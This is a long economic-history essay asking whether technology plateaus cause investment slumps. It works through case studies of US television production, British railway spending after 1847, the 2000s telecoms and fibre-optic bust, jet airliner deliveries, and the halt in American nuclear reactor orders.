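| 1962 | 6,471 | 48.9 | 450 |
| 1963 | 7,130 | 50.3 | 750 |
| 1964 | 8,107 | 51.6 | 1,500 |

The FCC stopped approving new television stations on 30 September 1948 (Broadcasting Telecasting, 1951). It was short of channels and meant to pause for a few months. Disputes over colour and wartime shortages of materials extended the freeze to three and a half years, until the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) allowed new approvals. By then there were only 108 stations, and half the nation was without television, according to Time's *TV Thaw*.

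Yet television sets kept selling during the freeze. Companies made more than seven times as many in 1950 as in 1948, because the existing stations still reached plenty of buyers.

Production then fell by 28% in 1951. The drop was much larger in August, when factories made about 255,000 sets in five weeks, compared with 702,000 in four weeks a year earlier. During the Korean War, the government had restricted consumer credit under Regulation W to hold down inflation, and had put a 10% tax on television sets. Merchants thought the credit rules had reduced their sales more than the tax or the dispute over colour had, according to Television Digest (1950). Television Digest (1951) reported that officials at the Federal Reserve, which ran the credit rules, disagreed and also blamed the usual summer lull, colour and saturation.

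A rough estimate suggests that the freeze made the television market fill up early by excluding homes that were out of range of a station. In 1951, only about 10 million homes had a television, while 42 million had a radio. If half of those 42 million were out of range of a television station, about half of the homes within range already had a set, and about 70% did a year later.

The colour dispute was about which system the country should adopt. A family that bought a black-and-white set in 1951 risked owning an outdated one within a few years, so it had reason to wait. If this reduced sales, it was because people expected television to improve, and a plateau would have removed that reason to wait.

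Congress moved to relax the credit rules in the summer of 1951. Manufacturers cut their prices, and by the end of August the Television Digest (1951) was reporting that stocks of unsold sets were shrinking. After the freeze ended, the number of commercial stations rose from 108 in 1952 to 402 in 1954. Production in 1953 was almost back to its 1950 level.

### Fewer set makers, and a full market

As with cars, many firms entered the television industry and most of them left. *Dominance by birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) traces the histories of American radio and television firms and finds that former radio makers dominated the small group of survivors. Wang, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compares the United States with Britain. Both countries had a rush of entrants followed by a shakeout, but each stage came later in Britain, although television went on sale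 commercially in both countries after the war. If a halt in technical progress had caused the shakeouts, they should have come at about the same time. Wang argues that economists have paid too little attention to differences in demand.

The longest downturn came after 1955. Production fell by 37%, to 4.9 million sets in 1958. New buyers were running out. In the year to June 1954, 5.6 million homes acquired their first television, but only 2 million did in the year to June 1959. By 1960, 87% of households had a television.

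A recession in 1957 and 1958 explains the sharpest part of the fall. Production rose by 29% in 1959, even though the market was more saturated than before. But production did not pass its 1955 level until 1964, and saturation is the likelier reason for that delay.

Like carmakers in the 1920s, television makers adapted by selling better sets to people who already had one. Television Digest (1960) forecast that the average factory price would rise from $144 to about $150 that year as buyers chose larger and better-furnished models. Second sets also became common. By 1962 there were 60.8 million televisions in the country, some of them broken, according to Radio Annual (1964), and about 49 million homes with television.

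### Colour, and why an improvement may not sell

Colour gave the industry a new product just as the black-and-white market was becoming saturated, but production fell far short of RCA's forecasts. In 1954 RCA predicted that Americans would have about 10 million colour sets in five years, according to its magazine Radio Age (1954). The whole industry made about 370,000 from 1954 to 1959. At the end of 1955 RCA expected to make more than 200,000 colour sets in 1956, but the whole industry made 90,000 that year.

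The first colour sets cost about $1,000 and had a 12-inch picture, and there was little to watch in colour. NBC planned three colour programmes a week by the end of 1954. Kiver (1955), in *Color TV Today*, noted that later sets had 21-inch tubes and fewer parts, but that the public owned no more than 30,000. Sales stayed almost flat from 1956 to 1959.

RCA kept developing colour sets through the flat sales of the late 1950s, which could easily have looked like proof that buyers did not want colour. Reitan lists a new RCA design for nearly every year from 1954 to 1961, when the company brought out the first really bright picture tube. Production of colour sets more than tripled in 1962 and reached 1.5 million in 1964.

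Manufacturers began selling three-dimensional (3D) television sets widely in 2010, but most sets required viewers to wear special glasses, and few people cared enough about the effect to do so. By 2017 the leading makers had dropped the feature. They kept investing in screens, focusing on sharper pictures and better contrast. Buyers' rejection of 3D did not mean that they or the manufacturers had lost interest in television.

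American television's resolution plateaued for more than half a century, because broadcasters kept to the 525-line standard that the FCC approved in 1941. Over the same period, sets became bigger, brighter and cheaper and gained colour. Reitan wrote in 1997 that colour's slow start might be a bad sign for high-definition television, which seemed to offer buyers less than colour had, but high definition went on to replace the old standard.

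The television industry grew from almost nothing to reach nearly every home during that plateau. Records of set makers' investment are again missing, but their yearly production never fell by half between 1947 and 1964, so sales give no sign of an investment winter. Policy best explains the 1951 slump, while recession and saturation best explain the one after 1955. The end of improvements in picture sharpness caused neither slump, because sharpness had been fixed before most Americans had seen a television.

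## Railways, fibre-optic networks and jet airliners

British railways and American telecoms companies left better records of their investment than the makers of cars, radios and televisions did. In both industries, spending collapsed while the technology was still improving. Jet airliners, by contrast, can show what happens to investment after a plateau, because their cruising speed has hardly changed since the late 1950s.

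### British railways after 1847

Railway companies' capital spending rose almost ninefold in the three years before its peak in 1847. The table uses figures from Odlyzko and also shows spending in 1847 consumer prices.

| Year | Capital spending (£ millions) | In 1847 prices (£ millions) | Share of national income | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 2.0% | 970 |
| 1844 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
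| 1845 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 33.3 | 4.2% | 6,032 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 1.7% | 7,336 |
| 1856 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 1.2% | 8,707 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 12.8 | 1.4% | 10,433 |

By 1850 real spending was 59% below its peak, and it stayed below half the peak in every year to 1860. This was a long investment winter, but it followed an extraordinary boom. Even in 1856, the year of lowest spending, railway companies spent about 75% more in real terms than in 1844, and roughly as much as at the height of the previous boom in 1839. During the 1850s they opened 3,800 miles of line, almost as much as the whole network of 1847.

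A financial panic in 1847 and a depression in 1848 help to explain when railway spending began to fall, but not why it stayed down in the prosperous early 1850s. Total investment in the British economy rose from £47 million in 1850 to £59 million in 1853, while railway spending fell.

Poor returns are a better explanation. Odlyzko (2012) reports in *The Railway Mania* that promoters promised new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year, and that many investors hoped for £3,000. The lines cost 50 to 100% more than promised and seem to have brought in only £1,000 to £1,500. Investors who had hoped for yearly revenue of 15% of the building cost, before running expenses, therefore got between 2.5% and 5%. Odlyzko (2024) reports in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* that the average dividend on ordinary shares was 1.83% in 1850 and still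 3.06% in 1858. British government bonds paid 3 to 3.5% at the time, with far less risk.

The poor returns were due largely to where the companies built. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, found that districts which got their first station between 1843 and 1850 had far fewer people than those that already had one. They also removed each stretch of line in turn from a digital map of the network to see whether passengers could still make their journeys by another route. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no alternative route, but by 1850 this was true of only 18% of those same stretches. Each company still had a reason to expand, because rivals might otherwise take its traffic. Some managers also falsified their accounts, but Odlyzko argues that this temporarily hid the poor returns rather than causing them.

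Meanwhile, trains were getting faster. *Time is money* (Leunig, 2006) uses old timetables to calculate average straight-line speeds between towns. On 50 important routes, the average rose from 22.7 miles per hour in 1850 to 28.4 in 1870 and 36.9 in 1910. On minor routes, where trains made more stops, it rose only from 17.8 to 20.4. The dates are too far apart to show changes within the 1850s, but a 25% gain in twenty years on the important routes does not look like a plateau.

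By one account, the top speed of British trains did not rise between 1848 and 1888, though ordinary journeys became much faster. *Speed of Trains*, a newspaper item of 1888, quotes a letter about that summer's race between express trains to Edinburgh. The best run of the week, from Crewe to Preston, averaged about 63 miles per hour. The letter's writer recalled that in May 1848 a Great Western engine had covered the 53 miles from Paddington to Didcot in 47 minutes, or about 68 miles per hour.

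Large-scale building resumed in the 1860s, when the network grew from about 10,000 to 15,000 miles. This growth required no technical breakthrough. Towns wanted railways, but hardly anyone would buy ordinary railway shares, so contractors and financiers raised the money through bonds, preference shares (which pay a fixed dividend first) and more obscure arrangements. That boom also ended badly, with crashes in 1866 and 1867.

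The railway mania of the 1830s had gone better. Share prices collapsed, but spending kept rising until 1839, and investors eventually made money, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Spending fell by 56% from 1839 to its low in 1843, or about 44% after allowing for falling consumer prices, a drop too small to count as a winter.

### The telecoms bust and the dot-com crash

The American telecoms bust came at about the same time as a crash in internet shares, and people often treat the two as one event. The Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and had lost more than three quarters of its value by October 2002. But information technology as a whole did not have an investment winter. American businesses' real spending on computers, software and communications equipment fell by 11% in 2001, then rose by 4% in 2002 and 20% in 2003, according to Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information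 Technology Investment*.

Telecoms companies cut their spending far more. The table gives Doms's figures for capital spending by listed American telecoms service providers. The 1994 and 2001 figures are calculated from the percentage changes Doms reports, and the 2003 figure is an estimate from the first half of the year.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 1994 | about 42 |
| 1995 | 47 |
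| 2000 | 121 |
| 2001 | about 91 |
| 2002 | 49 |
| 2003 | over 55 |

Spending fell by 60% in two years, to roughly its 1995 level, and in 2003 it was still less than half its peak. Government data show a fall of only 7% in 2001, rather than 25%, though Doms suspects that these data understate the decline. Spending by new local phone companies fell by nearly 80% between 2000 and 2002, and spending by builders of long-distance fibre networks fell even more. Demand for optical fibre in North America was 72% lower in 2003 than in 2000, according to Laser Focus World's *Optical Fiber Market Still Out of Balance*. The bust easily passes the threshold for size, and three years of weak demand for fibre suggest that it also lasted long enough to count as a winter, at least for the network builders.

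Doms estimates that telecoms companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in spending on information technology in 2001 and nearly all of it in 2002. Internet start-ups probably accounted for much less. Doms's two rough estimates of their share of the fall between 2000 and 2002 are 7.5% and 13%.

The timing differed too. A year after the Nasdaq peaked, suppliers of fibre equipment were still optimistic. Hecht reports in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that attendance at their main American conference more than doubled to 37,806 in March 2001. In 2003 only 15,023 people came.

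The share-price crash did matter to the network builders, because they depended on outside money. The internet provider PSINet went bankrupt in 2001. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, followed in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was then the largest in American history, and investigators uncovered about $11 billion of accounting fraud at the company. *Boom and Bust*, a 2001 PBS television report, estimated that 250,000 telecoms jobs were lost that year, three times the number lost at internet companies.

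### How better equipment deepened the glut

The network builders had prepared for traffic that did not arrive. Internet traffic may have doubled every three months for a short time in 1995 and 1996, a sixteenfold annual rate. Hecht traces the claim that it was doubling this fast to a 1996 WorldCom report, and analysts, journalists and the FCC kept repeating it after growth had slowed. AT&T's internet traffic only doubled in all of 1997, but few people in the industry took much notice when Odlyzko reported this in early 1998.

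Traffic was doubling every year, but the capacity of fibre was growing faster because of wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one glass fibre, each carrying its own signal. Before 1996 a fibre carried a single channel, at up to 2.5 gigabits per second. The first commercial multiplexed systems carried eight such channels, or 20 gigabits per second. By 2000 the best systems carried 160 channels and 400 gigabits per second, and a few years later 1,600 gigabits. Capacity was still growing, but the rate had fallen from about 115% a year to about 60%.

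A company could therefore multiply the capacity of a cable already in the ground by adding equipment at the ends and amplifiers along the way. Companies kept laying new cables anyway, and American fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. If every route had the same number of fibres and the best equipment of its day, the extra routes would have multiplied capacity by 2.2 and the better equipment by 20, or about 45 together. Traffic that doubled each year would have multiplied by 16 over the same four years. Companies had no need to install all that equipment, so much of the fibre stayed unused.

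The glut brought prices down. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in the summer of 2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Customers gained, but companies that had borrowed to build networks, expecting to charge the old prices, could not repay their lenders. Technical improvement had made existing networks less valuable, and builders of AI data centres run the same risk.

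Estimates of how much fibre was in use vary because they measure different things. The 95% in the Deseret News headline is the share of fibre that was idle. The Dallas Fed put use of the long-distance network at below 3% in April 2001, down from 15% in 1988. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 10% of fibres carried traffic and only 10% of the channels in those fibres were lit. TeleGeography's estimate implies that about 1% of the potential channels were in use.

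Such numbers exaggerate the waste. Digging a trench is expensive and extra fibre is cheap, so a sensible company lays more than it needs at first. Carriers argued that only lit fibre should count as supply. In Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, representatives of the fibre maker OFS blamed the low figures on pessimistic assumptions and a misunderstanding of how carriers use their networks, though OFS had an interest in selling more fibre. At the same time, companies had spent little on the connections from the main network to homes and offices, so many customers could not get the fast service that the long-distance lines could have supplied.

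Some of the fibre was probably never used. In an email to network engineers, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) gave his impression that much of the fibre laid around 2000 stayed unused because better fibre came on the market, though he based this on conversations, not firm data. Companies pulled some of the newer fibre through empty ducts left from the boom. Perez's idea that a crash leaves behind infrastructure for later growth therefore fits the ducts better than the fibre.

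Capability did not plateau before the telecoms bust. The recession of 2001 probably made the bust worse, but telecoms companies were still cutting back in 2002, when businesses in general were buying more information technology again. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had contributed to the boom by encouraging many new companies to enter the market. Spending on research held up better than spending on networks. American companies' own spending on communications research rose from $11.1 billion in 2000 to $15.2 billion in 2001.

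### Jet airliners since 1958

Airliner speeds have been on a plateau for more than 65 years. The Boeing 707 entered service in October 1958 and cruised at about 550 miles per hour, some 200 miles per hour faster than the last large propeller airliners. Today's long-distance jets cruise at about 560. Air resistance rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so flying slightly faster uses a lot more fuel.

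Concorde, which the British and French governments paid to develop, was the main attempt to move beyond the plateau in airliner speed. From 1976 it carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. But it burned roughly three times as much fuel per seat as a Boeing 747, and the United States banned airliners from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. Most airlines that had reserved Concordes did not buy them. Only 14 entered service, all with British Airways and Air France, which retired them in 2003. Boeing had given up its own supersonic airliner in 1971, when Congress stopped funding it.

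The 747, which entered service in 1970, flew at about the same speed as the 707 but could carry more than twice as many people. Its engines had a large fan at the front that pushed most of the air around the engine's core. For the same thrust, moving a lot of air slowly takes less fuel than moving a little air fast. Later engines sent an even larger share of the air around the core, and manufacturers also made wings more efficient and airframes lighter. New airliners delivered in 2019 burned about 40% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those delivered in 1970.

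Flying also became much safer. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with about one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Range improved as well, and since 2018 passengers have been able to fly nonstop from Perth to London.

Airlines carried about 100 million passengers in 1960, 310 million in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019. Cheaper tickets brought in people who could not have afforded to fly in 1960, and rising incomes and looser regulation helped too. The industry could expand without faster aircraft, although passengers may still have wanted them.

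Aircraft manufacturers had deep slumps. Boeing delivered about 375 airliners in 1968 but only about 100 in 1972, and it cut its workforce around Seattle from about 100,000 to under 40,000. Measured by number of aircraft, deliveries fell by more than half for several years. This exaggerates the fall in investment, because one 747 could replace two 707s and cost much more. McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed and the new European company Airbus were also developing large airliners at the time. The slump came more than ten years after speed levelled off, and deliveries had grown enormously in between. A recession and the airlines' earlier rush to order aircraft explain the slump better than the plateau does.

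Airliner deliveries later fell again, from 1,606 in 2018 to 723 in 2020 for Boeing and Airbus combined. The causes were even clearer this time. Regulators had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and the pandemic then stopped most air travel. In 2021, deliveries recovered to more than half their 2018 level. Airliner speeds had a long plateau, and at least one slump might count as a winter for a single manufacturer, but there is no sign that the plateau caused the slump.

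### Choosing the measure of capability

In the 1960s many people in aviation assumed that speeds would keep rising. Boeing put the 747's cockpit above the main deck partly so that airlines could load freight through the nose, because it expected supersonic aircraft to take over much of the passenger traffic. A forecaster who measured airliners by speed and knew that it would not rise again might well have predicted that investment would dry up.

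It is easy to say in hindsight that fuel use, safety and range mattered more, but this kind of reasoning can be abused. A complicated product has so many qualities that one of them is nearly always improving, and a defender of the technology can cite that one to deny a plateau. The claim that plateaus cause winters could then never be disproved, because any technology that kept its investors would turn out to have been improving in some respect.

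It is safer to base the measure of capability on what customers pay for, and to choose it before looking at what happened to investment. Airlines could buy more speed in the 1970s, but nearly all of them declined to pay Concorde's price. When fuel became expensive, some had their pilots fly more slowly to save it. For railways, the average speed of ordinary services is a better measure than the record speed, since few passengers travelled on the record-breaking train.

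Customers' priorities can also change. In 1958 passengers valued speed, and jets replaced propeller aircraft on the main long-distance routes within a few years. Once a flight across the Atlantic took seven or eight hours, most passengers valued a cheaper ticket more than an even faster flight.

Even the right measure of capability may be a poor guide to investment, because it measures the benefit to customers rather than investors' returns. Customers of fibre-optic networks cared about the price of carrying data, and the fall in that price helped to bankrupt the companies that had built the networks.

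## Why orders for nuclear plants stopped

American utilities ordered 41 nuclear reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975. They ordered two in 1978, then none for decades. Orders had almost stopped before the accident that many people blame, the partial melting of a reactor's core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

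Orders for nuclear plants fell suddenly in the mid-1970s, even though Americans used more electricity in most years and utilities kept planning coal-fired plants. An explanation therefore has to cover both why orders fell so suddenly and why utilities lost interest in reactors in particular.

### Orders, cancellations and losses

The table uses figures from the US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The agency counted a plant as ordered when a utility signed a contract for the reactor and the equipment that makes its steam, after which the utility owed money if it backed out.

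| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Losses on the costlier cancellations ($ millions, 1982 prices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | – |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | – |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | – |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | – |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | – |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | – |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 241 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 587 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 126 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 1,392 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 1,317 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 5,794 |
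| Total | 251 | 100 | 9,457 |

The last column leaves out plants that cost their owners less than $50 million. It groups losses by the year the utility abandoned the plant, though the utility had spent the money earlier. Utilities lost about $10 billion on all 100 reactors together, nearly 7% of what they spent building power plants of every kind in those years. Two reactors in Washington state account for almost a quarter of that loss.

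Losses grew because utilities were cancelling reactors at a later stage. Before 1980 they cancelled only reactors they had not started building, but from 1980 to 1982 they abandoned 18 that were already under construction. The table understates how much utilities had scaled back their plans by the mid-1970s, because they postponed other reactors without cancelling them.

### Slower growth in demand

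Lower forecasts of demand were a reason for 52 of the 100 cancellations, shortage of finance for 44, changing regulations for 38, and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage for 18. State authorities had refused permission for six. Most cancellations had more than one reason. Many of these explanations came from the utilities, whose managers may find it easier to blame a national slowdown than cost overruns.

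Electricity use grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), a chapter of a report on nuclear power for the US Congress. Demand doubles in ten years at the first rate and in 27 at the second. Most utilities had made their forecasts by extending past growth. In 1972 they expected summer peak demand to grow by between 7.7% and 9.9% a year over the next few years, depending on the region. Then the Arab oil embargo of late 1973 pushed up fuel prices, electricity became more expensive and the economy slowed. By 1981 the regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2% a year.

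By then, utilities had ordered reactors for demand that never came. At the end of 1974 they had about 217 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in service or on order, but only 30 GW of it was in service. A large reactor produces about 1 GW. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at the yearly peak (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). That margin rose to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975.

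By the accelerator formula, a slowdown in growth from 7.1% to 2.6% would cut construction of plants that last forty years by almost half. Orders fell much further because utilities already had more plants on the way than they needed.

Slower growth in demand should have hurt every kind of power plant, but utilities cancelled about 110 GW of nuclear capacity and only 23 GW of fossil-fuel capacity. In 1982 they still planned to finish 43 GW of coal-fired plants between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 GW of nuclear. The Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing, mainly because they would have replaced plants burning expensive oil and gas.

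### Utilities that could not raise money

Privately owned utilities were building 88 of the 100 cancelled reactors. In 1965 such companies raised 30% of their capital from outside investors, and by 1980 they needed to raise 53%, on much worse terms. The return on new A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% in 1965 to 10.3% in 1975 and 13.4% in 1980. Utility shares sold for 2.3 times the book value of the companies' assets in 1965, 0.8 times in 1975 and 0.7 times in 1980. At the 1980 price, a company that needed $100 million had to issue shares with a book value of about $143 million, which diluted existing shareholders' holdings, so many managers preferred to build less.

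State commissions set the price of electricity, and they usually let a utility charge customers for a plant only once it was running. Until then, the utility recorded a return on the money it had tied up but received no cash. By the early 1980s, almost half of the industry's return to shareholders consisted of these recorded returns that had not been received in cash.

Customers' electricity bills rose suddenly once a reactor opened. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a $2 billion reactor that replaces an old oil-fired plant. In its first year, the reactor saves $263 million in fuel but adds $471 million in capital charges, so customers pay $208 million more. If fuel prices rise by 9% a year, customers are better off overall by the eighth year. Many state commissioners served terms of only four or five years and were under pressure to keep prices down in the short term.

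Shareholders bore only part of the loss when a utility cancelled a plant. Commissions most often let the utility recover its spending from customers over ten years, without a return on the unpaid balance. Under this arrangement, by the agency's central estimate, shareholders bore about 28% of the loss, customers 30% and taxpayers 43%.

But lack of money cannot explain every case. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that could still borrow, cancelled four reactors in August 1982 at a loss of $1.9 billion. It gave lower demand as the reason.

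High interest rates also contributed, but they peaked too late to explain the fall in orders. General interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, after utilities had stopped ordering reactors. High rates mainly raised the cost of reactors already under construction, and slow building raised it further. In one Office of Technology Assessment example, with 12% interest and 7% inflation, interest and rising component prices add 30% to the real cost of a reactor that takes eight years to build and 48% to that of one that takes twelve.

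### Rising costs and longer building times

A typical reactor completed in 1971 cost about $430 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and excluding interest. One completed in 1978 cost $1,020, and the median for reactors due between 1983 and 1987 was $1,725. Reactors that received construction permits in the late 1960s took five to seven years to build, but those with permits from 1971 to 1974 took about ten. The cost of coal-fired plants rose less, and they still took about five years to build.

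Reactors came to need far more labour and materials to build. A plant begun in 1967 took 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt, while plants due for completion between 1982 and 1985 took an average of 21.6 hours. The length of electric cable per megawatt more than doubled. Structural steel supports cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality in an ordinary building, almost entirely because of inspections and paperwork.

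New safety rules caused much of the increase. Engineers found unexpected problems as larger reactors came into service, and regulators made utilities correct them, sometimes in plants that were already half built. According to Koomey and Hultman, builders made these corrections harder by starting many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

National rules cannot explain the differences in cost between plants, however. Duke Power expected its McGuire reactors in North Carolina to cost $840 per kilowatt, while the Shoreham reactor on Long Island was on course to cost about $3,500, although both companies had the same federal regulator. Wages and the length of the building season explain some of the gap. Experience also helped, as a utility's next plant cost 8 to 10% less for each one it had built before. Utilities never gave regulation as the only reason for a cancellation,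 which fits the view that regulation contributed to cancellations by making reactors slower and more expensive to build.

Costs had started to climb before orders fell. Reactors with permits from around 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt, and those with permits from 1970 and 1971 cost $900 to $1,300. But builders did not finish the second group until 1976 to 1978. Studies published as late as 1977 still found nuclear power cheaper than coal in most of the country, and utilities cited the loss of this advantage mainly for the later cancellations. By 1982 the Energy Information Administration expected new reactors to be clearly cheaper than new coal-fired plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states. Rising costs therefore probably did more to prevent a recovery in orders than to start the decline.

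### Opposition and the accident

In 1976 California barred new nuclear sites until the federal government had dealt with spent fuel and waste. Utilities blamed this law for the loss of two planned reactors and, in part, two more. Opponents also had indirect influence through lawsuits, demands for stricter rules and campaigns against higher electricity prices. These effects are hard to separate from those of regulation and finance, but there were few outright refusals.

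The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 came too late to have stopped orders. Of the 100 cancellations up to 1982, 52 came before 1979. Koomey and Hultman count later cancellations too, and put the share before 1979 at about 40%. They also point out that Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian's well-known history of the American industry, subtitled *How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, first appeared in 1978.

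The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, gives the accident a larger role. Its *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that delays and costs then soared at plants under construction, and that the United States stopped building as a result. The claim about delays and costs is well supported. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then demanded local evacuation plans. Owners also learned that an accident could cost them over $1 billion even if it harmed nobody outside the plant. But a utility could still finish a reactor quickly. Florida Power & Light completed its second St. Lucie reactor in 1983 after six years, although it cost about 50% more than the first.

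It is impossible to know whether orders would have resumed in the 1980s without the accident, but few utilities had a reason to place any because they had so much spare capacity.

### Whether reactors always get more expensive

Most manufactured products become cheaper as their makers gain experience. Researchers disagree about whether nuclear power is inherently an exception or became one because the United States handled it badly.

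France is a good test because conditions there were favourable. A single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered standard reactors in large batches and managed the construction itself. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that costs still rose. The table shows the later estimates from *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012).

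| Series | Size (megawatts) | Reactors | Built | Average building time (months) | Cost per kilowatt (thousands of 1998 francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 | 6 | 1971–1979 | 63 | 4.9 |
| CP1 | 900 | 18 | 1974–1985 | 65 | 5.5 |
| CP2 | 900 | 10 | 1976–1987 | 67 | 6.5 |
| P4 | 1,300 | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 | 6.9 |
| P′4 | 1,300 | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 | 8.4 |
| N4 | 1,500 | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 | 11.0–13.3 |

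The lower figure for the N4 series leaves out one exceptionally expensive reactor. The French government had published only yearly totals, so Grubler divided each year's spending among the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then declines. Other assumptions change the figures, but the cost still rises, by about three quarters even from the highest estimate for the first series to the lowest for the last. The learning rate from CP0 to P′4 is roughly −14%.

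Grubler attributes the increase mainly to changes in design. EDF began with a reactor licensed from the American company Westinghouse, then moved to a larger one, replaced American components with French ones, and finally adopted an entirely French design. Each change made some of the builders' experience less useful. After 1981 EDF also slowed construction to keep its teams together while there was less to build, so the decline in building contributed to the rising costs.

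Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) thought that researchers had relied too heavily on France and the United States. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, they collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much more slowly in many countries than in the United States and fell continuously in South Korea, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

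In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest. Slow construction is one of the main reasons reactors are expensive, and a utility has to pay the interest. Their objection is right for someone deciding whether to order a reactor. But overnight cost better measures whether the plant itself has become harder to build, which is what Lovering and colleagues wanted to know.

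They also objected to the data. The French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, which would raise the overnight total from €73 billion to €83 billion. Including them would change the trend only if they were unevenly divided between early and late reactors. Some of the falling American costs come from small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s, which are a poor guide to reactors many times their size. The South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They also complained that the data were not public, but the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, now offers the data for download in a summary with the same title as the study.

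The best argument in the reply comes from Lovering and colleagues' own results. From the 1970s onwards, costs rose in almost every country they studied, and South Korea is the only clear exception. But the rate of increase varied so much between countries that the technology alone can hardly have determined it. The case that costs can fall over a whole national programme depends on the unaudited South Korean figures.

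*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015) takes a position between the two. It uses the disputed French audit figures and finds that larger reactors cost more, but that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. In Grubler's estimates, however, the cost of the 900-megawatt reactors rose by one-third between the first and third series. The two sides still disagree about how much France learned by repeating a design, but both regard changing the design as expensive.

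The United States did not get even that benefit. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first. They traced much of the gap between expected and actual costs to conditions that vary by time and site. Commonwealth Edison's Byron reactors in Illinois, for example, were expected to cost about 90% more than its similar Zion reactors of ten years earlier. Experience still kept some utilities' costs below those of other companies building at the same time, but new rules and extra work raised costs for everyone.

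### Countries that kept building

The oil shock of 1973 made American utilities cut back, but the French government responded by deciding to order about 13 GW of reactors within two years. EDF then ordered five or six reactors a year and built them in an average of 76 months, compared with 108 for a large sample of American reactors. The French reactors eventually supplied nearly 80% of the country's electricity.

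EDF had government backing, so it did not need to persuade shareholders or state commissions. But its forecasts were as poor as those in the United States. In 1973 planners expected France to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430 billion. By about 1980 they could see they were building too much, and EDF's debt had passed 100 billion francs. Orders dropped sharply after 1981. France began building only four reactors of the N4 series, and then none until 2007.

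So orders also stopped in France, several years later, without a serious accident at home or effective public opposition. Political support and easy finance can keep an industry building after its market slows, but in France they did not do so indefinitely.

South Korea first imported large foreign reactors and later developed its own design. One company designs, builds, owns and operates the plants, which the Breakthrough Institute suggests may have helped keep costs down. China has also built many reactors to standard designs. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet*, seven of the reactors completed in a single year were of one Chinese model, the CPR-1000. China had three reactors in 2000 and more than 50 by the early 2020s. Both countries needed a great deal of new electricity while they were building, so their experience does not show that standard designs alone would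 have kept American orders going.

### Whether reactors stopped improving

American reactors reached a plateau in size at about 1,100 to 1,300 megawatts. But utilities had wanted larger reactors mainly because they expected them to produce cheaper electricity.

Utilities cared more about how much of the time a reactor ran, and early reactors disappointed them. Around 1980 the average American reactor produced less than 60% of what it would have produced at full power all year. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%, after years of better maintenance and shorter refuelling stops. This large improvement in capability came while nobody was ordering new reactors. It benefited the owners of existing plants but did not make a new plant much cheaper to build.

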